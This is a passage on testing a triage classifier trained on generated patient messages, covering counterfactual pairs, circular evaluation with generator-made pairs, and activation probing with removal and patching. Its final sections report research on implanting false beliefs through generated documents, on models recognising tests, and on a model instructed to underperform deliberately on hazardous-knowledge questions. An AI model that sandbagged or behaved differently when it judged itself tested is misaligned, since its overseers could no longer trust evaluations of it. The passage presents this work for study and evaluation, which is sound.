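In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) used both kinds of edit in one experiment. They tested 12 systems that write reviews of research papers, built on models such as GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. Language models edited 133 published papers to produce 391 *soundness-critical* versions and 540 *soundness-neutral* ones.

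A soundness-critical edit breaks the link between a paper's results and its claims. One edit changed a claim that a system beats text-only baselines into a claim that it beats all existing models. Other edits weakened a result but kept the conclusion that depended on it. Soundness-neutral edits switched between British and American spelling or between active and passive sentences, added small language errors, or disturbed the layout.

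Three researchers checked 92 of the soundness-critical versions. They judged that 90.2% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, 91.3% were plausible and 79.4% were minimal. Their agreement on whether an edit damaged soundness was low, at 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The neutral edits got a lighter check, in which one of the two authors read ten examples of each type and found no change of meaning.

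Dycke and Gurevych compared each system's review of an edited paper with its review of the original, using the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive statements and the overall score. A good reviewer should become more critical after a damaging edit and stay much the same after a harmless one. None of the 12 systems showed a significant difference between damaging and harmless edits on any measure.

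The reviews changed about as much after harmless edits, which didn't affect a paper's soundness, as after edits that introduced a flaw. In a sample of 48 papers, the overlap in content between reviews of the original and of a harmlessly edited version ranged from 0.27 to 0.57, where 1 would mean the reviews made the same points. Without the harmlessly edited versions, a tester might have taken a changed review as a sign that the system had noticed the flaw.

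The control was an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the planted flaw and lowered its score. The test easily detected the difference, but it might miss a system that notices one flaw in ten, so the result doesn't prove that the systems never notice faulty reasoning.

A clinic can likewise use label-preserving pairs to measure background noise. If an irrelevant edit typically shifts the student's log-odds of "urgent" by 0.5, a shift of 0.6 after changing a clinical fact is little evidence that the student used that fact.

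### When an edit changes more than intended

Adding "I'm really frightened" to a message changes its tone, but it also makes the message longer and may give a nurse reason to worry about how severe the pain is. If the student then changes its answer, developers can't tell which difference caused the change.

Gourabathina and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite the cases in their triage study. On the original cases, GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians (91.7% against 90.5%), but its accuracy fell by 10.1 points when the patient's language became more emotional or colloquial. Because the rewriting might have altered medical content as well as tone, they repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority answer had stayed the same after the edit.

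Averaged over all the tone and gender edits, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points of accuracy on these cases, Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2. The physicians' accuracy changed by only 0.8 points, partly because the cases were selected for having a stable majority answer among them. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that two versions can get the same yes-or-no answer without being clinically equivalent. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) also found that gender and style edits affected models more than people, and suggests that text written by a language model may hide or omit relevant symptoms.

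A third version of the message can help separate the effect of the frightened sentence's content from the effect of its length. If that sentence adds four words, a nurse can add four neutral words, such as "I'm writing from home," to another copy. A student that changes its answer only for the frightened version is responding to more than length. This takes extra work, so the clinic might do it only for features the student seems sensitive to.

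### Untested details and distant cases

A pair tests only the detail that someone thought to alter. Nurses would probably think of tone, age and gender, but few would think to test the combination of opening a message with "Hi" and ending it with "Thanks". A student that relies on that combination could pass every other pair. Audits of the generated data can suggest more details to alter, but they also miss some.

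Even for a listed detail, a few pairs are weak evidence. If the student passes all ten pairs that test how long a symptom has lasted, its true failure rate on such pairs could still be as high as 26%.

Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. A failure shows that the model's boundary between labels is wrong near a particular case, but a pass can't show that the boundary is right, since nobody can test every possible edit. A pass is even weaker evidence about cases far from the starting message. In the test of ChatGPT Health, the service never underrated the urgency of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, in 128 responses. But for worsening asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes, it told patients to wait 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses. Pairs built only around the textbook emergencies would not have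 revealed these errors.

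## When a generator writes the altered pairs

Writing pairs by hand is slow. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) cites one project in which editing a text and verifying the result took four to five minutes and cost about $0.80. A language model can edit hundreds of messages in that time, so developers often use one. If the same model wrote the training cases, the test becomes circular.

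### How the circle closes

Making an altered pair requires choosing which detail to change, how to word the new version, and what label to give it. When a generator makes these choices, it follows the same patterns that shaped the training cases, so a student model that learned those patterns can pass the test by relying on them.

A generator that follows the alarm-symptom rule will probably make an urgent message routine by replacing the chest pain with a sore elbow. It is unlikely to keep the chest pain and change only whether climbing stairs or pressing on the ribs causes it, so its pairs probably won't test the detail its student ignores. If it does write a pair about rib pain that a doctor has already checked, it may label that message urgent, and a student that copied the mistake will be scored as correct.

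The wording can let a student pass even when every label is right. In this invented example, the generator's instruction was to make an urgent message routine:

| Version | Expert label | Student that reads only the tone |
|---|---|---|
| Original: "New knee two weeks ago and now my calf is swollen and warm. I'm really scared, please help!" | urgent | urgent |
| Generator's edit: "New knee two weeks ago and my calf feels fine. Just letting you know, thanks!" | routine | routine |
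| Nurse's edit: "New knee two weeks ago and my calf feels fine. I'm really scared, please help!" | routine | urgent |

The generator removed the dangerous symptom, as instructed, but it also made the tone calmer. If it does this in 90 of 100 pairs, a student that judges only by tone would have a consistency (the share of pairs with both answers right) of 90%. On pairs where nurses changed only the symptom, its consistency would be zero. Nurses checking the generator's labels would not find the problem, because they would agree with every label.

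In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured similar effects for ordinary test questions. They had seven language models write tests and take them. To allow for differences in difficulty, they divided each model's score by the average score of all seven. This ratio was 0.103 higher on a model's own maths tests than on human-written ones, and 0.058 higher on its own tests of language understanding.

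They also measured three sources of the advantage separately. In maths, the ratio rose by 0.092 when the model labelled human-written questions, by 0.025 when it chose the questions, and by 0.021 when it reworded human questions. The order was the same for language understanding. Wrong labels contributed most because a model tends to repeat its labelling mistakes when it answers. The experiment used o3-mini in place of people to measure the effect of question choice. Its models also took the tests themselves, whereas a student trained on generated cases might depend more on wording.

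### Side effects of rewriting

A model told to change one feature of a text and nothing else may still change other things. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, gave GPT-4o this instruction, but it corrected typos anyway. To test how much this matters, they added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. GPT-4o then rewrote each review to switch its first letter from a vowel to a consonant, or the reverse, and a preference model scored the results.

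The first letter should not affect the score. But when they compared the originals with the rewrites, the preference model seemed to give lower scores to texts that began with a vowel, and the apparent penalty grew as they added typos. They solved this by comparing two rewritten versions, as Bharadwaj and colleagues later did. Both had corrected spelling, and the estimated effect stayed near zero.

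This works only if the side effects are the same in both directions. Corrected spelling cancels out because GPT-4o corrects it either way. But if the tone becomes calmer only with "make it routine", rewriting the message as urgent would probably bring the fear back. The pair would then still differ in tone, and the student that relies only on tone would still pass.

### LIBERTy and structural counterfactuals

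Another approach is to specify in advance how every detail of a text arises. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built three datasets this way in *LIBERTy* to compare methods of explaining a classifier's decisions. The texts are interviews with nurses about their work, forum posts by patients, and personal statements by job applicants.

Each dataset has a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that compute each detail, or *concept*, from its causes and random noise. In the patients' posts, for example, the strength of a headache (0 for absent, 1 for mild, 2 for strong) is

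$$H=\mathrm{round}(0.7M+0.4S+0.3L+0.3N+\varepsilon),$$

limited to the range from 0 to 2. Here $M$ is 1 if the patient has migraine, $S$ is 1 for sinusitis, $L$ and $N$ are the strengths of light sensitivity and nasal congestion, and $\varepsilon$ is the noise. GPT-4o then writes the post from the list of symptoms, a persona with a job and a hobby, and an outline based on a real forum post.

The altered version is a *structural counterfactual*, which takes three steps:

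1. Keep the noise, persona and outline that produced the original text.
2. Set one concept to a new value.
3. Recompute every concept that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again.

For a migraine patient with strong light sensitivity, no congestion and noise of 0.3, the formula gives 1.6, which rounds to a strong headache. Without the light sensitivity, it gives 1.0, a mild headache. The method holds the other causes fixed but updates whatever the changed cause affects. GPT-4o always picks its most likely next word, so random word choices don't add further differences.

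For a classifier $f$ that gives a probability for each label, the effect of changing concept $C$ from $c$ to $c'$ in one text $x$ is

$$\mathrm{ICaCE}_f=f(x^{c\to c'})-f(x),$$

where $x^{c\to c'}$ is the altered text. If the probability of migraine falls from 0.80 to 0.55, the effect on that label is −0.25. The effect across the whole population of texts is

$$\mathrm{CaCE}_f=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(C=c')]-\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(C=c)].$$

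The *do* notation means that the experimenter sets the concept's value. Simply comparing posts with and without light sensitivity would also compare migraine patients with others.

Because the equations are known, developers can check whether a student gives each concept the right weight. Toker and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on the generated texts and added up the absolute changes in their label probabilities. They compared these totals with the true effects on the label, which they calculated by simulation:

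| Concept changed | True effect | DeBERTa | T5 | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's gender | 1.271 | 1.192 | 0.743 | 1.314 |
| Nurse's age | 1.154 | 0.758 | 0.512 | 1.045 |
| Applicant's race | 0.636 | 0.715 | 0.742 | 0.522 |
| Applicant's age | 0.913 | 0.613 | 0.513 | 0.503 |

All three models underreacted to an applicant's age. The totals measure only the size of a change, so a close match doesn't prove that the model's answers moved in the right direction.

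Toker and colleagues criticize CEBaB, an earlier benchmark in which people edited restaurant reviews. They argue that a human edit only approximates what the text would have been if the concept had differed, so comparing a model's edits with it measures how well the model imitates human editors. Explanations based on model-written edits had done best on CEBaB. On LIBERTy, these explanations had an average error of 0.55, compared with 0.34 for a method that looks up similar existing texts. The comparison favours the lookup method because its texts come from the same process as the reference answers, while the editing model was not given the equations.

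For the clinic, a nurse's edit may be the better reference. If the clinic's equations included the fact that dangerous symptoms frighten patients, removing the symptom would also make the tone calmer, and the student that relies only on tone would pass. To detect that student, developers would have to control the tone as well as the symptom.

Toker and colleagues call their counterfactuals "silver" because both the process and the texts are synthetic, and they acknowledge that GPT-4o may express a concept differently than people do. Thirteen annotators found 94.2% of the intended concept values in the texts, but only 84.7% in the personal statements. The annotators rated the pairs 4.44 out of 5 for plausibility.

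In one of the printed pairs, the edit was supposed to remove a patient's slight weakness, but GPT-4o also reworded much of the post. It added that she struggles to keep up with her young niece and nephew, which hints at the weakness again.

Toker and colleagues argue that realism isn't essential for their purpose, since they only compare explanations with the behaviour of the classifier being explained. But their labels come from equations rather than experts. A clinic that built such a dataset could learn whether its student model recovers a known rule, but not whether the nurses use that rule.

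### Models that edit cases to change their own answers

Researchers use *self-generated counterfactuals* to test whether a model knows which details its own answers depend on. The model classifies a case, edits it so that its answer should change, and then classifies the edited case in a new conversation.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on predicting income, house prices and heart disease from two to four features. With so few features, they could collect a model's answer for every combination of values and find the smallest edit that would change the answer.

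When the prompt simply asked for an edit, the edits changed the models' answers on the income task 97.1% of the time, but they were usually much larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 overshot the smallest sufficient edit by an average of 16% to 50% of the dataset's full range, depending on the task. To make a house expensive, it set every feature to its largest possible value in 46% of cases. When the prompt asked for the smallest edit, edits on the income task changed the answer only 36.3% of the time. Across all tasks, the models found the smallest sufficient edit 2.9% of the time with the first prompt and 14.9% with the second.

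Such a model could make edits that are too large, which produces easy pairs far from the line between urgent and routine, or edits too small to change the label.

The model also needs a new conversation to judge its edit. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested seven models by asking them to revise maths problems so that the answer became a given number. In a new conversation, the models gave that number for only 0% to 13% of their revised problems. For Mistral Small, the figure rose from 0% to 86% when the original problem and the instruction to revise it were still in the conversation. A generator that labels its own edits in the same conversation may likewise just repeat the label it was aiming for.

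In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on film reviews and natural language inference. Each doubling in model size raised the share of successful edits by about 12 percentage points. Asking a model to name the key evidence first made its edits match human-marked evidence more closely but change its answer less often. An edit that looks sensible to a nurse can therefore be a poor guide to what the model relies on.

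In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result for ordinary explanations. When other models were given explanations from 18 models, they made 11% to 37% fewer errors in predicting those 18 models' answers to similar cases, though 5% to 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. The researchers used real records that differed in at most two features as the similar cases, partly because an earlier method of editing records had produced medically inconsistent breast cancer patients. Few free-text messages in a clinic's archive would be that similar to one another.

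These experiments all test whether an edit changes the model's own answer, while the clinic needs edits that change the expert label. The results are a reason to check a generator's edits, but they don't measure how often its pairs would be wrong by the nurses' standard.

### Which part of the circle each remedy breaks

The table shows whether each remedy removes the generator's influence over the three decisions.

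| Remedy | Choice of detail | Wording | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model edits and labels | partly | partly | partly |
| Experts check the edit and the label | no | only if they look for side effects | yes |
| Experts write fixed rules for the edits | yes | yes | only if experts check it |
| Experts choose the detail and a model writes | yes | no | only if experts check it |
| Experts write and label the pairs | yes | yes | yes |

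Using several models helps when their faults differ. In *Silencer*, seven models pooled their ideas for questions, reworded one another's questions and compared answers. The average correlation between their tests and human-written ones rose from 0.655 to 0.833. But pooling won't remove the cues and mistakes that generators share.

A different model is also a better judge of whether an edit changed the label. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 models with 90 people on this task. Models from a different family than the model that wrote the edits agreed with people best, if they had not been fine-tuned on the task. But the share of edits that the best judge counted as successful still differed from the human share by an average of 22.8 percentage points, so the clinic can't leave the label check to a model.

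Having experts check many cases is expensive. Gourabathina and colleagues collected 7,356 annotations from physicians for their triage study, but these covered only 2,454 of its 6,232 scenarios. The nurses should also compare the two versions after labelling and note anything else that changed. In the study of automatic reviewers, people judged that about a fifth of the damaging edits they checked were not minimal.

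A fixed rule, such as replacing "36.8" with "38.8", leaves the rest of the wording unchanged. It suits numbers, negations and simple substitutions, but it can produce contradictions, such as a temperature of 38.8 followed by "no fever", so someone still has to read the results.

When experts choose the detail and a model writes the edit, the test can include facts that the generator would have missed, such as the stairs. *The MedPerturb Dataset* splits the work this way for style, using fixed instructions for Llama-3-8B to make a patient sound more unsure or more expressive. The model still chooses the wording, so it can still introduce unintended changes.

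Developers can use a small set of human-written pairs to check how far to trust the generator's pairs. The nurses take 50 of the generator's pairs and write their own altered version of each original, changing the same detail. At four to five minutes each, this takes about four hours. Suppose the student gets 45 of the generator's pairs right but only 24 of the nurses'. It gets 23 right only in the generator's version and two only in the nurses'. The difference is 42 points, with a margin of error of about 16, so the student's good results on the generator's other pairs are weak evidence that it learned the nurses' judgment. If the two scores were about equal, developers could use the larger generated set with more confidence, although with only 50 pairs they could still miss a gap of ten points.

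## Probing the model's internal representations

Every test so far examines a student's answers. Developers who have the student's weights can also examine the numbers it computes while producing them. They can use these numbers to find out whether the student represents generated and real messages differently, and then test whether that difference affects its triage decisions.

### Activations and linear probes

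A small encoder such as DistilBERT splits a message into words and word pieces, turns each one into a list of 768 numbers, and recomputes these lists in six successive layers. These numbers are the model's *activations*. A special marker at the start of the message has its own list, and the student's final step computes the label from it. Here $h$ denotes the marker's activations at a chosen layer.

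A *linear probe* is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of these numbers:

$$P(\text{generated})=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Developers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on messages whose source they know, and leave the student itself unchanged. Dividing $w$ by its length gives a direction $v$ of length 1. The further a message's activations lie along $v$, the more "generated" it looks to the probe.

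Simple probes are easier to interpret than complex ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a complex probe may compute the property from other information in the activations. Even a simple probe shows only that the information can be read from the activations. A nurse may notice that a message has no typing mistakes without letting that affect her decision, and a student's activations can likewise contain a provenance signal that doesn't affect its labels.

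### Training a provenance probe

The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect real messages, or the nurses' messages if the clinic has no real ones, and have the generator reword each without changing its facts or label.
2. Split the pairs into a training part and a test part, keeping both versions of a message together.
3. Run the student on every message and save its activations at each layer.
4. At each layer, train a probe to tell the two versions apart and score it on the test part.
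5. Train a control probe on random labels.
6. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the pretrained model that the student started from.

The rewording in step 1 keeps the probe from using differences in content, such as the share of emergencies.

Step 5 guards against overestimating what the probe's accuracy shows. With 768 weights and a constant, a linear probe can perfectly fit almost any labelling of up to 769 messages, so its accuracy on its training messages is uninformative. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a stricter control, the *control task*, which uses random labels that follow a pattern a probe can memorize. For patient messages, developers can flip a coin for each complaint and give every message about that complaint the same label, in both parts of the data. The difference in accuracy between the provenance probe and the control probe then shows how much easier provenance is to read than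 an arbitrary grouping.

These are invented results for three of the six layers, with 200 test messages:

| Layer | Provenance, student | Provenance, starting model | Random labels, student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 61% |
| 3 | 95% | 94% | 63% |
| 6 | 93% | 86% | 58% |

Provenance is easy to read in the student, but nearly as easy in the starting model, which has never seen the clinic's data. Most of the signal therefore comes from pretraining on ordinary text. Only the seven-point difference in the last layer might come from the generated training messages, and its margin of error is about six points.

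Developers should also compare the probe with simpler ways of getting the same information. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, trained probes to predict whether a model's program would pass its tests. In one model, the probe had an AUC of 0.842, and a measure of the model's own confidence had an AUC of 0.838. In another, confidence did better than the probe (0.703 against 0.677). For provenance, the natural comparison is a discriminator that uses only the text. If word counts alone identify 95% of the generated messages, developers learn nothing new about those messages from a probe with the same accuracy.

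### Removing the signal

To test whether the student uses the signal, developers remove it and let the remaining layers finish the computation. They subtract the part of the activations that lies along $v$:

$$h'=h-(h\cdot v)\,v.$$

For example, if the activations were two numbers instead of 768, with $h=(5,1)$ and $v=(0.6,0.8)$, then $h\cdot v=3.8$ and $h'=(5,1)-3.8\,(0.6,0.8)=(2.72,-2.04)$. The new activations have no component along $v$, so the probe gives every message the same probability. Developers should subtract the average activations before the removal and add them back afterwards, because otherwise the removal can push every message's activations outside the range that the later layers normally receive.

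Removing one direction may leave provenance encoded along another, so developers train a new probe after each removal until no linear probe predicts provenance better than chance. They then measure the student's accuracy against the panel's labels, separately for real and generated messages. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions and measure accuracy again, repeating this for many random draws.

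| Change in accuracy after removal | Likely explanation | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| None on either kind of message | The student doesn't use the signal | The information survives in another form, or an earlier layer has already used it |
| Falls only on generated messages | The student relied on a cue that works only in generated text | The removal damaged clinical information that generated messages express in a standard way |
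| Rises on real messages | The signal was causing mistakes on real messages | The removal shifted all the probabilities, and the old threshold happened to be wrong |
| Falls on both, more than with random directions | The student needs something in the removed directions | That something may be clinical information instead of provenance |
| Falls on both, about as much as with random directions | General damage | |

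Developers can check for a shifted threshold by reporting the AUC as well, since it doesn't depend on where the threshold lies.

A null result can also mean that developers removed the wrong signal. The provenance probe may mostly detect the lack of typing mistakes, which is equally common in urgent and routine generated messages. Removing that signal would then leave the closing-line rule intact. To test that rule, developers should train another probe on generated messages with and without the closing question, matched on label, and remove that probe's direction.

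Random directions are a weak control. Suppose the student's final step is linear and computes its score for "urgent" as $u\cdot h+c$. Removing $v$ just before that step changes the score by exactly $-(h\cdot v)(u\cdot v)$. If $v$ is at right angles to $u$, the score stays the same, however well the probe predicts provenance. In 768 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to $u$, with a typical cosine of about 0.04. Removing a few random directions will therefore rarely change a label, while a direction any probe finds may well overlap with $u$ for reasons unrelated to provenance.

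### Copying the signal between matched messages

*Patching* replaces the signal instead of deleting it. Developers run the student on a real message and on its generated rewording, then copy only the component along $v$ from one to the other:

$$h_{\text{real}}'=h_{\text{real}}+\big((h_{\text{gen}}-h_{\text{real}})\cdot v\big)\,v.$$

The later layers now receive the real message with the provenance signal of the generated one. Suppose the student gives the nurse's message about the swollen calf a 31% probability of being urgent, and the patch raises this to 62%. Both versions have the same clinical facts, so the change suggests that the student's estimate depends partly on how generated a message looks. If patching in the other direction lowers the probability for the generated version, that strengthens the evidence.

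Copying all 768 numbers would be less informative because it would transfer every difference between the two messages, including any clinical detail that the rewording made clearer. Copying one component can transfer clinical information too if the direction carries it, so developers should compare the result with patches along other directions. They also have to choose a layer and a position in the text, and a patch in one place can miss a signal that the student uses in another.

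### Information that a model does not use

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used repeated removal to find out which grammatical information BERT needs to predict words. They trained probes for six properties, such as parts of speech, and removed every direction the probes found in BERT's last layer. In this part of the study, the word to be predicted was visible in the input, and BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly before any removal.

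| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Basic part of speech | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
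| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe easily identified where phrases begin, but removing that information did not harm word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing each property harmed prediction. Six properties are too few to establish a general rule, but the phrase result shows that a probe can detect information that has no effect on the model's output.

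The first row is weak evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. Removing them destroyed word prediction, but so did removing 738 random directions, because BERT has only 768. The evidence is much better for basic parts of speech, where targeted removal lowered accuracy by 32.2 points and random removal by only 4.5.

Elazar and colleagues also gave the removed information back as an extra input and retrained the final step. Word-prediction accuracy recovered fully when the removed information was basic parts of speech, but reached only 73.8% when it was grammatical relations, so that removal had also deleted other information. A clinic could run the same check after removing provenance from its student model. If giving the student model labels for which messages are generated doesn't restore its accuracy, the drop came from losing something other than provenance.

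The results also depended on the input. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing information about phrase boundaries lowered its accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points, somewhat more than random removal did. BERT may also use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which removal at the last layer would not affect. A clinic should therefore test several layers and use messages like those the student will receive.

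### When removing the answer changes nothing

A model may still use information even if removing it leaves the score unchanged. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, using a task where they knew which information mattered. Each case changes one noun phrase in a sentence, and the model has to decide whether the new sentence follows from the old one. "She bought a poodle" entails "She bought a dog", but "She didn't buy a dog" entails "She didn't buy a poodle". The answer depends on only two features: how the two noun phrases are related, and whether the context reverses the direction of entailment.

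The best-understood model in the study, a version of RoBERTa with extra training on such sentences, had an accuracy of 79.8%. Removing both features together, until linear probes could barely read them, raised accuracy by 0.3 points. A follow-up test removed the correct answer itself from the model's representations, and accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. In a similar model, removing the answer lowered accuracy by 16.5 points, so the method doesn't always fail, but a clinic couldn't know in advance whether it would work on its own model.

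It seems unlikely that the model would represent both features so clearly and use neither, though it may have found another way to the answer. Rozanova and colleagues suspect that the removal took away too little. Each round removes only a few directions when a property has two or three possible values, and a large model may store the same information many times over. Provenance has only two values, so a clinic's test could have the same problem. A model might also store provenance nonlinearly, for instance in whether two numbers have the same sign, which no linear probe can detect but a later layer can use.

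An alternative, *mnestic probing*, keeps only the directions that the probes found and deletes everything else. Adding back the directions for the correct answer raised accuracy quickly, and much more steadily than adding back random directions. Directions for the relation between the noun phrases gave a similar result, but those for the context did hardly better than random ones.

For the clinic, mnestic probing would test how well the student labels messages using only the provenance directions. If it still got 85% of generated messages right, those directions would contain most of what it needs to label them. A single random control isn't enough for this test either, because in the study as few as three random directions sometimes restored the full accuracy and sometimes fell far short of it.

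### Damage to other information

A fall in accuracy is hard to interpret if the removal also affected clinical information. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how often such operations do only what they should. They had BERT fill the gap in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ... the door", where the verb should agree with the singular "boy", not with "keys".

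They judged each operation on two measures, using separate probes trained on other sentences. *Completeness*, $C$, measures how fully the operation changes the target, in this case the number of "boy". *Selectivity*, $S$, measures how well it leaves other information alone, in this case the number of "keys". They combined the two into a reliability score:

$$R=\frac{2CS}{C+S}.$$

An operation that removes nearly all the provenance signal ($C=0.9$) but disturbs much of the clinical information ($S=0.4$) would have a reliability of only 0.55.

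Every method Canby and colleagues tested did better on one measure only by doing worse on the other, and none was reliable at every layer. Methods that remove a property were far less reliable than methods that change its value, for example from singular to plural. This is a reason to prefer patching to removal, although the study did not test patching and covered only one grammatical task in one model.

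The clinic can use the same kind of separate probes. Before the removal, developers train some of these probes to read clinical facts, such as recent surgery or a sudden onset of symptoms. If they do much worse after the removal, the student may be making more mistakes because it has lost those facts.

Changing a model's activations can also worsen its answers much more easily than improve them. Miglani and colleagues pushed a code-writing model's activations along the direction that separated correct programs from faulty ones. The model solved 43.3% of the problems without any push and 42.9% with pushes in random directions. Pushing towards "faulty" lowered the figure to 29.8%, but pushing towards "correct" also lowered it, to 38.8%. The probe detected more than programming style, because it still worked, though less accurately, on programs that differed by one small edit. But knowing that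 a program is faulty isn't enough to know which line to change. Similarly, even if a probe can detect when the clinic's student is wrong, developers can't count on using it to correct the student.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Training a student only on patient messages is *narrow fine-tuning*, which can leave traces in the model's activations even when it reads unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 language models fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as stating false facts or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens.

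The researchers then translated this average difference into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary". In a subliminal learning experiment, a model had learned a preference for cats from number sequences that never mentioned them, and the words for that model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers scaled up the difference and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model wrote text much like its training data.

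To measure how informative these traces are, the researchers had GPT-5 work out what each model had been trained on without access to the training data. GPT-5 identified the general subject for 91% of the models when it had the traces and could ask the models up to five questions, but for only 39% without the traces, even with 50 questions.

They also tested whether the trace affected the models' predictions. In three models trained on false facts, they used patching to replace the component along the trace with the original model's. The models became worse at predicting their own training documents. Two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that the trace was a form of overfitting.

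As a control, they used the difference between the activations of two randomly chosen tokens in the original model. They chose this over a purely random direction because the model is likely to use such differences, while a random direction may have no effect on any later computation. A clinic can build a similar control from the difference between the activations of two randomly chosen messages.

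The trace in the clinic's student would mostly reflect its training on patient messages, which the developers already know about. To isolate the generator's influence, they could train two copies of the student from the same starting model, one on generated messages and one on the same messages after nurses have reworded them. The difference between the copies' activations would then mainly reflect wording. The methods that turn a trace into words rely on a model that can generate text, so the developers would have to adapt them for a small encoder.

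Adding unrelated text to the training data weakens the trace. One ordinary web document for every ten training documents made it much fainter, and with equal numbers of each, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the subject. In one Llama model, the added text also weakened the false belief the training was meant to instil. A faint trace can therefore result from varied training data, so it doesn't show that the model learned nothing undesirable.

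### Implanted facts and the realism of training documents

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 40,000 generated documents that treated a false claim as true, for example that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They wanted to know whether a model came to represent the claim as it represents genuine knowledge. To measure this, they had to separate it from a provenance signal.

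A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. The exceptions were the most absurd claims, such as a different law of gravity, which the probe often classified as false.

Slocum and colleagues then ran a harder test. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a single model, and added to the test 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained each probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out. They included true implanted claims because these also came from generated documents, so a probe that only recognized synthetic training would misclassify them.

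These probes still identified most of the false claims. They missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended. When Slocum and colleagues left the true implanted claims out of the probes' training, the probes detected more of the false ones, probably because they could then use any trace of synthetic training as a sign of falsehood.

Even with that control, one probe seemed to rely partly on an artifact. It responded to how normal a statement seemed, and the generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text did. A clinic's probe for "urgent" could also rely on an artifact if the student learned about urgency only from generated messages, so the probe needs real messages, both urgent and non-urgent.

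They also asked models how realistic the training documents looked. Before training, Llama 3.3 70B rated the documents on most subjects as clearly generated, but it still learned the false claims in them. It often rated them nearly as artificial as documents that opened with a warning that they were fake. Explicit warnings in the training documents weakened the model's belief in only the most absurd claims. Either the model didn't take realism into account during training, or it did and learned the claims anyway.

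After training, the models rated documents on the subject they were trained on as more realistic than the original model had, and sometimes as more realistic than real web text. If the clinic's student is a language model, asking it whether a message looks generated is therefore a poor test. Training may have changed how realistic it rates messages, and a correct answer wouldn't show that its triage depends on whether a message was generated. However, these experiments concerned factual claims and didn't test models on expert-labelled judgments.

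### Models that recognize tests

A language model may also behave differently when a case looks like a test. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used a probe on Llama 3.3 70B to separate test prompts from ordinary use. The probe had an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions and 0.584 for prompt length. Across four sets of safety tests, it classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts in each set as tests. The probe may be partly detecting format, because it also tended to mistake real users' maths questions for tests.

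To test whether the probe's signal affected the model's behavior, researchers told the model to deliberately do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding the probe's direction to the activations recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence to the prompt suggesting that the model was in real use recovered 83% of it.

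The weak effect of the probe direction doesn't prove that recognizing a test is harmless. The model did badly because the prompt told it to, so its recognition of a test may have had little to do with its poor performance. The experiment also shows why controls matter. Nguyen and colleagues tried 15 other directions, each linked to a concept, and the best recovered about 25%. One for Japanese emoticons, which have no obvious connection to the task, recovered about 22%.

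If the clinic's student is a language model, it might also react to signs of a test and do better on tidy test messages than on real ones. Developers can check for this by giving it the same message in the nurses' test format and in the clinic's inbox format, then comparing its answers.

Developers of large models increasingly want to inspect activations because a model's answers and written reasoning may not reveal enough. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes it more urgent for the company's interpretability team to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor activations. A clinic can more directly check what a probe suggests. If removal or patching indicates that the student depends on generated wording, nurses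 can reword 50 messages and see whether its answers change.
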